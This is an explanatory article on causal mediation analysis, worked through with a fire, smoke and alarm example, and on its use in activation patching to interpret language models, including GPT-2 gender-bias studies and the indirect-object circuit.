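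The names of these effects vary between papers. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, defined the pure direct and total indirect effects. Pearl called the pure direct effect the "natural direct effect" and the pure indirect effect, which is 0.64 for our alarm, the "natural indirect effect". Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, follows a common later usage in which the "natural indirect effect" is the total indirect effect, 0.48. This usage is convenient because the two natural effects add up to the total effect, 0.28 + 0.48 = 0.76. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by using "pure natural" and "total natural".

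### What share does smoke mediate?

The percentage of fire's effect that smoke mediates depends on which indirect effect we want to measure, and both of the following figures are correct. Smoke mediates 84% if we divide the pure indirect effect by the total effect (0.64/0.76), and 63% if we use the total indirect effect instead (0.48/0.76).

The 84% is the share of the effect that smoke could produce alone, as if a fog machine made exactly the smoke that a fire would have made, but without the fire. The 63% is the share that would disappear if fires stopped changing the amount of smoke, as if a filter removed only the smoke a fire adds. The second share is smaller because, even with the filter, heat would still set off some of the alarms that smoke would have set off.

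When the two routes reinforce each other, the order is reversed. *Causal Inference in Statistics* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) gives an invented example of a training programme that raises the share of students who pass an exam by 46 percentage points, partly by getting them to do more homework. Extra homework raises the pass rate from 20% to 30% outside the programme, but from 40% to 80% within it. Without the rest of the programme, the increase in homework it causes would add only 3.5 points, about 8% of the effect. But if the programme didn't change how much homework students did, its effect would shrink by 14 points, or 30%. An official who wants to replace the programme with a cheap homework campaign needs the 8% figure.

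A fume hood that removes all smoke gives another figure, because it also removes smoke from burnt toast. With the hood on, the effect of fire is 0.3, so the hood eliminates 0.46 of the original 0.76, or 61%. This "portion eliminated" is useful to someone deciding whether to install a hood, but Miles points out that it doesn't measure mediation. Suppose fires did not affect smoke, and 10% of days were smoky with or without a fire. The total effect of fire would be 0.28 and the effect with the hood on would still be 0.3, so the portion eliminated would be −0.02 even though smoke would mediate none of the effect.

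Shares make even less sense when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. In a standard example that Pearl takes from Hesslow, a birth-control pill may cause thrombosis directly but also reduces the risk by preventing pregnancies, which can themselves cause thrombosis. If the pill added 3 cases per 10,000 women directly and prevented 2 through fewer pregnancies, its total effect would be 1 extra case and the "proportion mediated" would be −200%. Shellenberger (2024) advises against using this proportion alone as evidence for or against mediation.

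For some purposes only the direct effect matters. Pearl quotes an American court ruling on job discrimination that asks whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex "and everything else had been the same." The question describes a direct effect, with the employee's qualifications held at their actual level. An indirect effect through qualifications is a matter for schools and training programmes.

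### The regression method

For decades, most researchers who studied mediation used a method that the social psychologists Baron and Kenny proposed in 1986. Applied to the workshop, it has three steps:

1. Regress the alarm on fire. The coefficient c estimates the total effect.
2. Regress smoke on fire. The coefficient a estimates how much fire changes smoke.
3. Regress the alarm on fire and smoke together. This gives a coefficient b for smoke and c′ for fire.

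The product ab estimates the indirect effect, and c′ estimates the direct effect. In ordinary linear regression, c = c′ + ab. If c′ falls to about zero, the researcher concludes that smoke mediates the whole effect.

The method works if the true equations are linear, with no interaction and no hidden common causes, in which case the pure and total indirect effects are the same. But our alarm has an interaction, so b blends the effect of smoke without a fire (0.8) and with one (0.6). If half the days have fires, b is 0.7 and the estimated indirect effect is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The estimate would be close to 0.64 in a workshop where fires are very rare, and close to 0.48 in one with a fire nearly every day. It depends on how common fires are, even though the alarm is the same. The *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, written for clinical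 researchers, gives this as a reason to use the counterfactual definitions instead.

A common cause of smoke and the alarm is a more serious problem. In the earlier example, the alarm doesn't respond to smoke, but an electrical short both fills the room with smoke and sets off the alarm. Suppose the heat of a fire also sets off this alarm, and every fire produces smoke. There is a short on half the days, and we toss a coin each morning to decide whether to light a fire.

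| Fire | Short | Smoke | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes |

The four kinds of day are equally common. Fire raises the frequency of both alarms and smoke from 50% to 100%, so c = 0.5 and a = 0.5. Smoke matches the alarm on every day, so b = 1 and c′ = 0. By the regression method, smoke mediates the whole effect. In fact it mediates none of it, and a fume hood would not prevent any alarms. The regression goes wrong because it compares smoky and clear days without a fire, and on those days smoke is always a sign of a short.

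Although we lit the fires at random, we can't tell from the records how much of the effect passes through smoke. An ordinary smoke alarm in a workshop where someone burns toast on half the days would produce exactly the same records of fire, smoke and alarm, and there smoke would mediate the whole effect. Randomising fire shows how fire affects smoke and the alarm, but not how smoke affects the alarm. Columbia Public Health's *Causal Mediation* notes that researchers often ignore this problem, which can affect randomised trials because such trials usually randomise the exposure and not the mediator.

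### The assumptions behind the formulas

Researchers can calculate the pure and total effects from records if they make certain assumptions. Miles lists these assumptions in terms of measured background variables C that fire doesn't affect, such as the time of day. The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of", and the bar means "among cases with the same".

1. Fire and the alarm have no unmeasured common cause: A(f, s) ⫫ F | C.
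2. Smoke and the alarm have no unmeasured common cause: A(f, s) ⫫ S | C, among days with F = f.
3. Fire and smoke have no unmeasured common cause: S(f) ⫫ F | C.
4. The alarm's response during a fire is independent of the smoke there would have been without the fire: A(1, s) ⫫ S(0) | C.

The pure indirect effect requires the fourth assumption with 0 and 1 swapped, A(0, s) ⫫ S(1) | C. Two more conditions apply throughout. Smoke that we set from outside must affect the alarm in the same way as smoke that arises by itself, and the records must include each relevant level of smoke both with and without a fire. The workshop with the shorts violates the second condition, even if somebody records the shorts, because smoke and fire always coincide on days without a short, so their effects can't be separated.

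Under these assumptions, Pearl's "mediation formulas" turn the records into effects. When there are no background variables to adjust for, they are:

pure direct effect = Σₛ [E(A | F = 1, S = s) − E(A | F = 0, S = s)] · P(S = s | F = 0)

pure indirect effect = Σₛ E(A | F = 0, S = s) · [P(S = s | F = 1) − P(S = s | F = 0)]

The direct formula averages the effect of fire at each smoke level, weighted by how often that level occurs without a fire. For our first alarm, this is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.28.

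Lighting fires at random guarantees the first and third assumptions. Randomising smoke as well would guarantee the second, but fire would then no longer determine smoke, so the experiment couldn't measure fire's effect on smoke, which any indirect effect depends on. Neither experiment can guarantee the fourth assumption.

The fourth assumption fails if fire affects a common cause of smoke and the alarm. For example, a fire might burn through a cable that powers both the ventilation and the alarm. Miles gives an example from a study of HIV patients in Nigeria, where the question was whether one drug combination failed more often than another because patients took it less reliably. Toxic side effects depend on which drugs a patient takes, and they might both make the patient skip doses and affect the virus in other ways. Assigning the drugs at random would not remove this problem.

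Even without such a common cause, the assumption is doubtful for the more basic reason that we can never observe A(1, s) and S(0) together. A(1, s) describes a day with a fire, and S(0) describes the same day without one. Robins and Richardson call this a "cross-world" assumption, and critics object that no data could show it to be false.

We can calculate how much the results depend on the cross-world assumption. Suppose experiments have established every probability in our first example. The alarm sounds in 30% of fires in clear air and 90% of fires with smoke, and 10% of days would be smoky without a fire. The experiments don't show whether the days that would be smoky anyway are also the days on which a fire would set off the alarm. Depending on how these days overlap, E[A(1, S(0))] could be between 0.2 and 0.4, so the pure direct effect could be between 0.12 and 0.32 and the total indirect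 effect between 0.44 and 0.64. If we also assume that smoke never silences an alarm that would otherwise have sounded, the ranges narrow to 0.22–0.32 and 0.44–0.54. We need the cross-world assumption to narrow them to single values, 0.28 and 0.48.

Pearl defends the assumption by deriving it from a causal model. If the noise terms in the equations for smoke and the alarm are independent, then the smoke a day would have had without a fire carries no information about how the alarm would respond to one. Researchers can then debate whether the noise terms share a cause, which is easier than judging a statement about two worlds directly. But independent noise terms are a stronger assumption than the absence of confounding in any experiment we could run, and that extra strength is what the critics reject. (The difficulty doesn't arise inside a neural network, which a researcher can run twice on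 the same input.)

### Experiments that also set the mediator

*Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) examines how much better researchers could identify mediated effects by manipulating the mediator as well as the cause.

In their parallel design, the researcher divides the days at random into two groups. In the first, the researcher sets only fire at random and lets smoke follow naturally. In the second, the researcher sets both fire and smoke at random. The first group shows the total effect and how fire changes smoke, while the second shows how the alarm responds to every combination of fire and smoke. For our alarm, the two groups would supply all the numbers in the example, and therefore the ranges above. Pearl had already proved that the same two experiments give an exact answer if the cross-world assumption holds.

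We can also get an exact answer by assuming that fire and smoke don't interact on any single day. The direct effect is then the same at every smoke level, and subtracting it from the total effect gives the indirect effect. We can partly check this assumption with the second group, which would show average direct effects of 0.3 in clear air and 0.1 in smoke, so the assumption is false for our alarm. Equal averages would not have proved it true, because interactions on different days can cancel out.

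The crossover design tests each unit twice. On Monday we light no fire and measure the smoke. On Tuesday we light a fire and hold the smoke at Monday's level. If the workshop is otherwise in the same state on both days, the alarm's response on Tuesday is A(1, S(0)), which no ordinary experiment can measure. We now have to assume that nothing carries over from the first test to the second. This would fail if soot from the first test changed the sensor's response in the second, or if a person remembered the first half of a psychology experiment. Robins and Greenland showed that a crossover trial that randomises only the exposure is not enough. Switching the fire on and off and letting the smoke follow gives us A(0, S(0)) and A(1, S(1)) for the same unit, but not A(1, S(0)).

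Researchers can often influence a mediator but can't set it exactly. For these cases, Imai and his co-authors also describe "encouragement" versions of both designs, in which the researcher randomly nudges the mediator, for example by opening a window. The results apply only to units that respond to the nudge. If opening the window clears the smoke only on windy days, the experiment provides no evidence about calm days.

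In *Yes, But What's the Mechanism?* (2010), Bullock, Green and Ha had agreed that regression on measured mediators is likely to be biased, but argued that experiments that manipulate a mediator have problems too. The manipulation may affect other mediators as well. This is hard to avoid in psychology, because an instruction meant to change one belief may change several. A manipulation may also change the mediator in only some people, and the mediator's effect on them may differ from its effect on everyone else.

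They also warned against multiplying average effects when those effects differ between people. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of day. On one kind, fires produce smoke, but the smoke detector is unplugged. On the other, the detector works, but ventilation removes all the smoke from a fire. On average, fire raises the probability of smoke by 0.5, and smoke raises the probability of an alarm by 0.5. The product is 0.25, but a fire would not set off the alarm on either kind of day.

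The parallel design would avoid this mistake, because its first group would show that fires have no effect on the alarm. Its weakness, which Bullock and his co-authors emphasised, is that its conclusions depend on manipulating one mediator cleanly. They concluded that researchers should expect to learn about mediators from a programme of many experiments rather than from any single study.

### Drawing the mediator at random

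Some statisticians avoid the cross-world assumption by changing the quantity they estimate. Instead of giving each day the smoke it would have had without a fire, they draw a smoke level at random from the days without one. If G(f) is a random draw from the distribution of S(f) among days with the same background variables C, the interventional indirect effect is:

E[A(1, G(1))] − E[A(1, G(0))]

*Statistical Learning in Mediation Analysis* (Benkeser, Díaz and Carone, 2021) illustrates the difference between the total indirect effect and the interventional effect with Joe, an older man who would develop heart disease only if he had diabetes. The total indirect effect involves Joe with diabetes but without heart disease. For the interventional effect, Joe's heart-disease status is drawn from older people without diabetes, so he might be assigned heart disease. The draws match the real distribution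 for the group, though not for each person.

Because the draw is random, it is independent of how the alarm would respond, so the fourth assumption is no longer needed. If fire doesn't affect any common cause of smoke and the alarm, the interventional effect has the same formula as the total indirect effect, and is again 0.48 for our alarm. Benkeser and colleagues point out that researchers can then run the same analysis and choose the interpretation according to whether they believe the cross-world assumption, and they question whether the choice should be made that way. If fire does affect a common cause, such as the damaged cable, the interventional effect is still identifiable as long as the researcher has measured that cause, but the total indirect effect generally is not.

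Miles objects that the interventional effect may not measure mediation. He proposes that any measure of an indirect effect should be zero if the exposure doesn't change any individual's outcome by changing the mediator. The interventional effect fails this test in the example above if the background variables don't show which of the two kinds a day is. Half of all fires produce smoke, so the random draw gives smoke to half the days, including half of those with strong ventilation and a working detector. The alarm sounds on a quarter of all days, those that have a working detector and are given smoke. If we draw from days without a fire instead, there is no smoke and no alarm. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 0.25, although smoke doesn't mediate an effect on any day. The interventional "total effect" is also 0.25, while the actual total effect is zero.

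Miles proves that this can happen even when all the assumptions needed to estimate the interventional effect hold. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had argued that it would happen only in "extremely unusual settings", because the cases where the exposure changes the mediator would have to be separate from those where the mediator changes the outcome. Miles replies that ruling out this separation requires a further assumption, and that the interventional effect can still have the wrong sign.

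In a variation on the example, suppose that a fire would set off the alarm through smoke on 2% of days. On 49% of days, the detector is unplugged. On the remaining 49%, ventilation removes all smoke from a fire, and a wiring error makes the alarm sound in clear air and stop in smoke. The true indirect effect is +0.02, and no day has a negative indirect effect. But fire raises the frequency of smoke by 0.51, and setting smoke from outside lowers the frequency of alarms by 0.47, so the interventional effect, their product, is about −0.24.

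The interventional effect does measure mediation under some further conditions, such as when the cross-world assumption holds or the exposure and mediator don't interact on average in the relevant groups. Without such conditions, it is still a valid answer to a question about policy. In the HIV study, the estimate was 0.0014 and not statistically significant. Miles explains that if the estimate were exact and every patient took the first drug combination, treatment failure would be 0.14 percentage points more common if adherence followed the pattern for the first combination than if it followed the pattern for the second. This wouldn't show that adherence mediates the effect for any patient. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) accepts Miles's objection and proposes a different kind of intervention on the mediator to overcome it.

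### Splitting the cause

Another approach divides the cause instead of intervening on the mediator. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) traces the idea to a thought experiment that Pearl used to motivate the pure direct effect. A drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. This question is about a modified drug, which somebody could make and test.

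For the workshop, we would treat a fire as having a smoke-making part and a heat-making part. The two always occur together in the records, but a clean gas flame has only the heat-making part. The separable direct effect is the effect of adding the heat-making part alone, and the separable indirect effect is the further effect of adding the smoke-making part. For our first alarm, the formulas predict that it will sound on 36% of days with a clean flame. We can check this by lighting such a flame on a sample of days, so the prediction doesn't depend on comparing two worlds.

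The method requires that the heat-making part not change the amount of smoke, and that the smoke-making part affect the alarm only through smoke. These conditions would fail if, for example, heat carried smoke away from the detector. Researchers must also measure the common causes of smoke and the alarm. Miles notes that the interventional indirect effect passes his tests under Robins and Richardson's separable-effects model.

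In *Causal effects of intervening variables in settings with unmeasured confounding*, Wen, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) apply a related idea to chronic pain, which can lead to death through opioid prescriptions and in other ways. Nobody can simply remove chronic pain, so the effect of removing it has little practical meaning. They instead consider the doctor's perception of the patient's pain when writing a prescription. They assume that this perception matches the patient's actual pain in the records, but training could lead doctors to prescribe as if the patient had no chronic pain. Wen and colleagues show how to estimate the effect of such a policy even if pain and death have unmeasured common causes. They still have to assume that perceived pain affects survival only through the prescription, and that they have measured the common causes of prescriptions and death, such as antidepressant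 use.

Statisticians disagree about whether a mediation question makes sense without an intervention of this kind. In *Causal mediation*, a post on his statistics blog, Andrew Gelman argues that understanding mediation means thinking about possible interventions at different places in a system. Pearl replied in the comments that it can be useful to measure mediation before anyone has an intervention in mind. For example, researchers may want to know how much of the effect of diet on heart disease passes through cholesterol to decide whether a cholesterol-lowering drug is worth developing.

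## Testing network components by replacing their activations

No ordinary experiment in a real workshop can measure A(1, S(0)), the alarm's response to a fire with the smoke at its no-fire level, but we can measure its counterpart in a neural network with two runs. First we run the network on a picture of the workshop without flames and save the activation that tracks smoke. Then we run it on the same picture with flames added, overwrite that activation with the saved value, and read the output.

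Unlike the soot in the previous section's crossover experiment, nothing carries over from one run of the network to the next, and we can hold any randomness fixed. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a researcher can compute a network's output on one input under any intervention. We therefore don't need the cross-world assumption. The burnt cable, which affects both smoke and the alarm, isn't a problem either, because we can read every value in both runs. However, the results describe mediation only in the model, not what sets off the real alarm.

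In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, Dobriban (2025) writes the output as o(x) = g(e(x), e⊥(x)), where e(x) is the mediator's activation on input x and e⊥(x) represents the rest of the network. Two inputs give four combinations of e and e⊥, and the effects are again differences between the values of g for these combinations. The names are inconsistent here too, since Dobriban uses "natural indirect effect" for the total indirect effect, while Vig and colleagues use it for the pure indirect effect.

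### Activation patching in two directions

Activation patching runs a network on one input, replaces an activation with its value from another input, and measures the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with a language model, which predicts the next word of a text. Given "The Colosseum is in", the model should predict "Rome".

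1. Choose a second prompt that differs only in the point of interest, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose an activation to test.
3. Run the model on one prompt and save the activation.
4. Run the model on the other prompt, but overwrite the activation with the saved value. All later layers compute as usual from the new value.
5. Measure how the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" have changed.
6. Repeat for every activation of interest.

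The second prompt determines what the experiment tests. The Louvre prompt changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of question. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate the activations that carry the language.

Researchers usually call the original prompt "clean" and the altered one "corrupted", and they can patch activations from either prompt into the run on the other. Let Y(a, M(b)) be the output on prompt a when component M has its value from prompt b, where 1 is the clean prompt and 0 is the corrupted one.

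| Direction | Prompt | Component's value | Effect | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring ("denoising") | corrupted | clean | pure indirect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) |
| Corrupting ("noising") | clean | corrupted | total indirect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) |

Restoring a component's clean value in a corrupted run tests whether that value is sufficient to bring back the clean output while everything that bypasses the component stays corrupted. Corrupting the component in an otherwise clean run tests whether its clean value is necessary for that output.

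Some researchers replace an activation with zero or with its average over a dataset, rather than with its value on a second prompt. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that projects use both, although critics object that a network may never produce such values by itself. The paper also automates the search for important components by starting at the output and working backwards through the connections that matter.

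### An alarm with two units

Suppose a network has a smoke unit and a heat unit. Both are 1 on a picture of a fire and 0 on a picture of the empty workshop. The output is 1 if the network predicts an alarm and 0 if it doesn't.

| The network predicts an alarm when | Corrupting the smoke unit | Restoring the smoke unit | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| either unit is on | output stays 1, effect 0 | output rises from 0 to 1, effect 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
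| both units are on | output falls from 1 to 0, effect 1 | output stays 0, effect 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

In the "either" network, someone who only corrupted components would conclude that the smoke unit does nothing, because the heat unit keeps the alarm on. Someone who only restored components would conclude the same thing in the "both" network, because the heat unit is still off. Testing the heat unit instead gives the same results. Corrupting both units at once has an effect of 1 in each network, although the separate effects add up to 0 in the "either" network and 2 in the "both" network.

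Heimersheim and Nanda recommend restoring for "either" circuits and corrupting for "both" circuits, since that finds every component in one pass. But a researcher looking for a circuit doesn't yet know which kind it is, so it is safer to restore and corrupt.

They illustrate another peculiarity of restoring with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, a component that moves information between word positions, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Corrupting the head or the neuron breaks the prediction. Restoring the neuron alone brings "Prize" back, because the network computed its saved activation from clean versions of everything earlier. Restoring the head alone doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. We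 therefore can't infer which earlier components a late component relied on from the fact that it passes the restoring test.

Path patching is a more precise technique that lets the new value reach only one chosen later component. It distinguishes two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot tell apart. A flame detector might affect the output only through the smoke unit, or it might affect the output directly while the smoke unit receives the detector's signal and amplifies or partly cancels it. Replacing the detector's activation changes the output in both cases, but sending the new value along just the direct path changes the output only in the second.

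### Gender bias and the choice of mediator

Vig and colleagues applied these ideas to gender bias in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They divided this change by the starting ratio to get a total effect of about 93. To find the pure indirect effect of a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and gave the neuron the activation it has when the sentence contains "man". They repeated this with 17 sentence templates and 169 professions.

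The experiments on attention heads used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). The intervention changed "she" to "he". In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, which has 144 heads, patching 10 heads together had as much effect as patching all 144. Six of the ten were in two neighbouring layers. The effect was not concentrated in this way in a network with random weights.

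Vig and colleagues picked the ten heads by repeatedly adding the one that increased the joint effect most. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so ten heads can match the full effect partly because others cancel out. Still, the separate effects of all heads added up to within about 11% of their joint effect, and the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total. There was therefore little interaction, which they called surprising for a nonlinear network. Knowing which components carry a bias doesn't provide a reliable way to remove it. Dobriban notes that nobody has yet developed fully rigorous methods for intervening on mediators found in this way.

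According to Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, this work popularised the practice of scoring every component by its indirect effect. Their survey compares the parts of a network that researchers have used as mediators:

- **Whole layers.** There are few of them, so testing them all is cheap. But everything the network computes from the input must pass through each layer. If we replace a whole layer's activations with those from another input, we get exactly the output for that other input. The layer mediates the entire effect, and we have learnt nothing about the route within it.
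- **Neurons.** A researcher can list them and test each one. But one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as capitalised words, animal names and single digits, and several neurons may share the work of representing one thing.
- **Attention heads.** They are far fewer than neurons, and they show how information moves between words. They too usually have several functions, and when a researcher disables one, others may compensate.
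- **Directions.** A direction is a weighted sum of activations. Smoke might correspond to 0.6 times one neuron's activation plus 0.8 times another's, and to patch it we would shift both neurons just enough to give the sum its value from the other input. Directions often match human concepts better than neurons do, but there are infinitely many. Researchers have to find them with a separate training procedure, which may pick up something that the network itself doesn't use.

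Mueller and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. Whole layers may be enough for someone who wants to know roughly where to edit a model, while directions are a better starting point for explaining its behaviour. (Whether a direction really stands for smoke needs tests of its own.)

The number of runs required also limits what researchers can test. Testing each of 144 heads takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts. There are 10,296 pairs of heads and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of heads, so nobody can test every combination. When a large model has too many components to test even one at a time, researchers often estimate each effect by multiplying the slope of the output with respect to the activation by the change in that activation. This scores all components at once, but the estimate can be wrong when the output doesn't change linearly with the activations. In the "either"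 network, for example, slopes measured where both units are fully on would give an estimated effect of zero for each unit.

### A bypass around every component

Most language models are transformers, in which each word position has a running sum of activations called the residual stream. In each layer, attention heads and a block of neurons called an MLP read the stream and add their results to it. The stream carries everything else past each of these components, so every head and MLP has a bypass by construction. For a head, the bypass also includes the other heads in its layer.

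Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out what this means for patching. The total effect of changing the prompt divides in the same way as fire's effect on the alarm, with an interaction between the component and its bypass:

interaction = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0))

The usual method, corrupting a component, measures the component's pure indirect effect plus its interaction with the rest of the network. The result therefore depends on what the rest of the network is doing at the time, though researchers have generally read it as the contribution of the component alone.

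The interaction comes from curvature. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B the change in the bypass, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the network's output with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. Then:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

If the later layers only added up their inputs, H would be zero and so would the interaction. In the two-unit alarms, the "either" output is min(1, m + b), where m and b are the smoke and heat units. This output levels off as more units come on, so the interaction is negative. The "both" output is max(0, m + b − 1), which stays flat and then rises, so the interaction is positive.

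The formula also explains why some earlier studies found little interaction. δ_M and δ_B are small when the two prompts are nearly the same, and Vig and colleagues used prompts that differed only in "she" and "he" in their attention-head experiments. To see how much this matters, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by pure and by total indirect effect and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

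| Task | Difference between the prompts | GPT-2 small | Lowest figure given for a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a verb agree with its subject | one word, singular or plural | 0.996 | – |
| Name the recipient of a gift | the names swap places | 0.919 | – |
| Gender bias | a word that indicates gender | 0.603 | – |
| Complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | the starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 | 0.10 (GPT-2 XL) |
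| Name the recipient of a gift | all names are new | 0.509 | 0.15 (GPT-2 medium) |

On the gift task, a single network's rankings in the two directions can be almost the same or quite different, depending on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. The interaction therefore depends on the pair of prompts as well as on the network.

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers that a compiler has built from a known program, because the right answer is then certain. These benchmarks can hide the problem because the networks store each variable separately, so contributions mostly add up. In 99 of 129 such programs, there was practically no interaction for any component. A method could therefore do well on them and still go wrong on a trained model.

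### Heads that change rank

The gift task uses prompts such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) traced this behaviour in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. "S-inhibition" heads use this information to steer later heads away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Two "negative name movers" push the output towards the wrong name. Wang and colleagues also found backup heads, which show their full effect only when the name movers are disabled.

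Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt had three different names, so no name was repeated. The outcome is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. In the labels, L9H9 means layer 9, head 9.

| Head | Role | Pure indirect | Interaction | Total indirect | Rank by pure | Rank by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
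| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | detects the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Restoring L9H9 in an otherwise corrupted run raises the correct name's lead more than restoring any other head does. Corrupting it in a clean run lowers the lead by only about a ninth as much, so the head resembles the smoke unit in the "either" network. L9H6, the other name mover in the table, is a more extreme case. Anyone who only corrupted heads would rank it third from the bottom and conclude that it harms the task.

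L8H6 and L5H5 resemble a unit in the "both" network. A signal that "John" is the repeated name has almost no effect on its own in a sentence with three different names, but it accounts for more than one point in the clean run, where the later heads receive the right names.

One reason corrupting a component can have little effect is that other heads, called backup heads, may take over part of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the other heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component was still detectable but appeared less than a third as important as it was. However, a negative interaction doesn't prove that there is a backup. Four of the heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups behave like name movers and have negative interactions, but three of them have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are working.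 Another backup head, L10H2, has an interaction close to zero, yet its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 once all the name movers are corrupted. To find out which heads compensate for which, researchers still have to disable heads in combination.

### Why removing all heads hurts less than removing 26

Corrupting only the circuit's 26 heads lowered the right name's lead by 4.75 points, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. Corrupting the circuit alone also lowered the lead more on 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. If those 26 heads were responsible for the lead, corrupting all 144 should have lowered it at least as much.

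The 118 heads outside the circuit explain this. They help while the circuit works, and corrupting them lowers the lead by 1.44. Once the circuit is corrupted, their clean activations push the model towards the wrong name, so corrupting them as well raises the lead by 1.08. The losses from corrupting the circuit alone (4.75) and the other heads alone (1.44) add up to 6.19, about 2.5 more than the loss from corrupting all heads together.

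This makes it harder to interpret a common test of circuits, in which researchers disable everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. Here the loss in that test is 1.44, which measures the effect of the outside heads only while the circuit is intact.

Testing components one at a time can also understate how much the network relies on them. In the task with years, corrupting one early MLP lowered the score for later years by 0.374, and corrupting another lowered it by 0.517. Corrupting both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the separate effects, because the two MLPs partly duplicate each other.

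A component may help or hurt the model depending on which other components are corrupted. Corrupting the negative name mover L10H7 normally improves the model's answer by 1.25 points, but by only 0.62 if the S-inhibition head L8H6 is already corrupted. If all the name movers are corrupted, L10H7 instead helps the model find the right name.

### Keeping the interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue against removing the interaction and ranking components by their pure indirect effect alone, because that ranking misses a different set of components. Nine heads in the circuit detect the repeated name or help to do so. All nine are among the top 26 heads when ranked by total indirect effect, but only L5H5 is when ranked by pure indirect effect.

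Another response is to use prompts so similar that the interaction almost disappears. This removes the disagreement between the two rankings, but only because the prompts no longer test the part of the mechanism that detects repetition. If the corrupted prompt only swaps John and Mary, the rankings nearly agree. But both prompts contain a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition barely change between them, and four of the nine, known as induction heads, drop out of the top 26.

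They propose reporting the interaction as a separate result. Measuring it takes little extra compute, since the clean and corrupted runs are needed anyway. Testing 144 heads in one direction takes 146 runs per pair of prompts, and testing them in both takes 290. A large interaction suggests that a component's score depends on the choice of prompts, and that ranking components one by one may miss part of the mechanism. The interaction's sign may indicate the component's role. In this circuit, the name movers had large pure effects and negative interactions, the heads that detect repetition had pure effects near zero and positive interactions, and the negative name movers had negative pure effects and positive interactions.

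These patterns can guide further experiments but can't replace them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues could recognise the roles because Wang and colleagues had already established them by disabling groups of heads. The circuit is also unusually modular, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues expect interactions to be hard to interpret where many components share a function. The same sign can also have different causes. The heads that detect repetition and the negative name movers both have positive interactions, but they relate to the S-inhibition heads in opposite ways. Corrupting an S-inhibition head makes both groups matter less, which means that the repetition-detecting heads help less and the negative name movers do less harm.

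### How many prompts, and which controls

Patching gives an exact answer for one pair of prompts, but the answer varies from pair to pair, and researchers usually want to know about a whole task. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact scores for the connections between components in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. A connection's score typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean, and often larger than its mean when they used the slope approximation.

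These figures can be used to choose a sample size. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Reducing it to 5% of the mean takes 100 prompts if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 400 if the two are equal. Weak components need many more prompts than strong ones. In the data on the gift task, the pure indirect effect of L9H9 has a mean of 2.575 and a standard deviation of about 1.2, so a handful of pairs is enough to show that it is positive. The backup head L10H2 has a mean of 0.126 and a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it takes about 60 pairs to establish even the sign of its effect.

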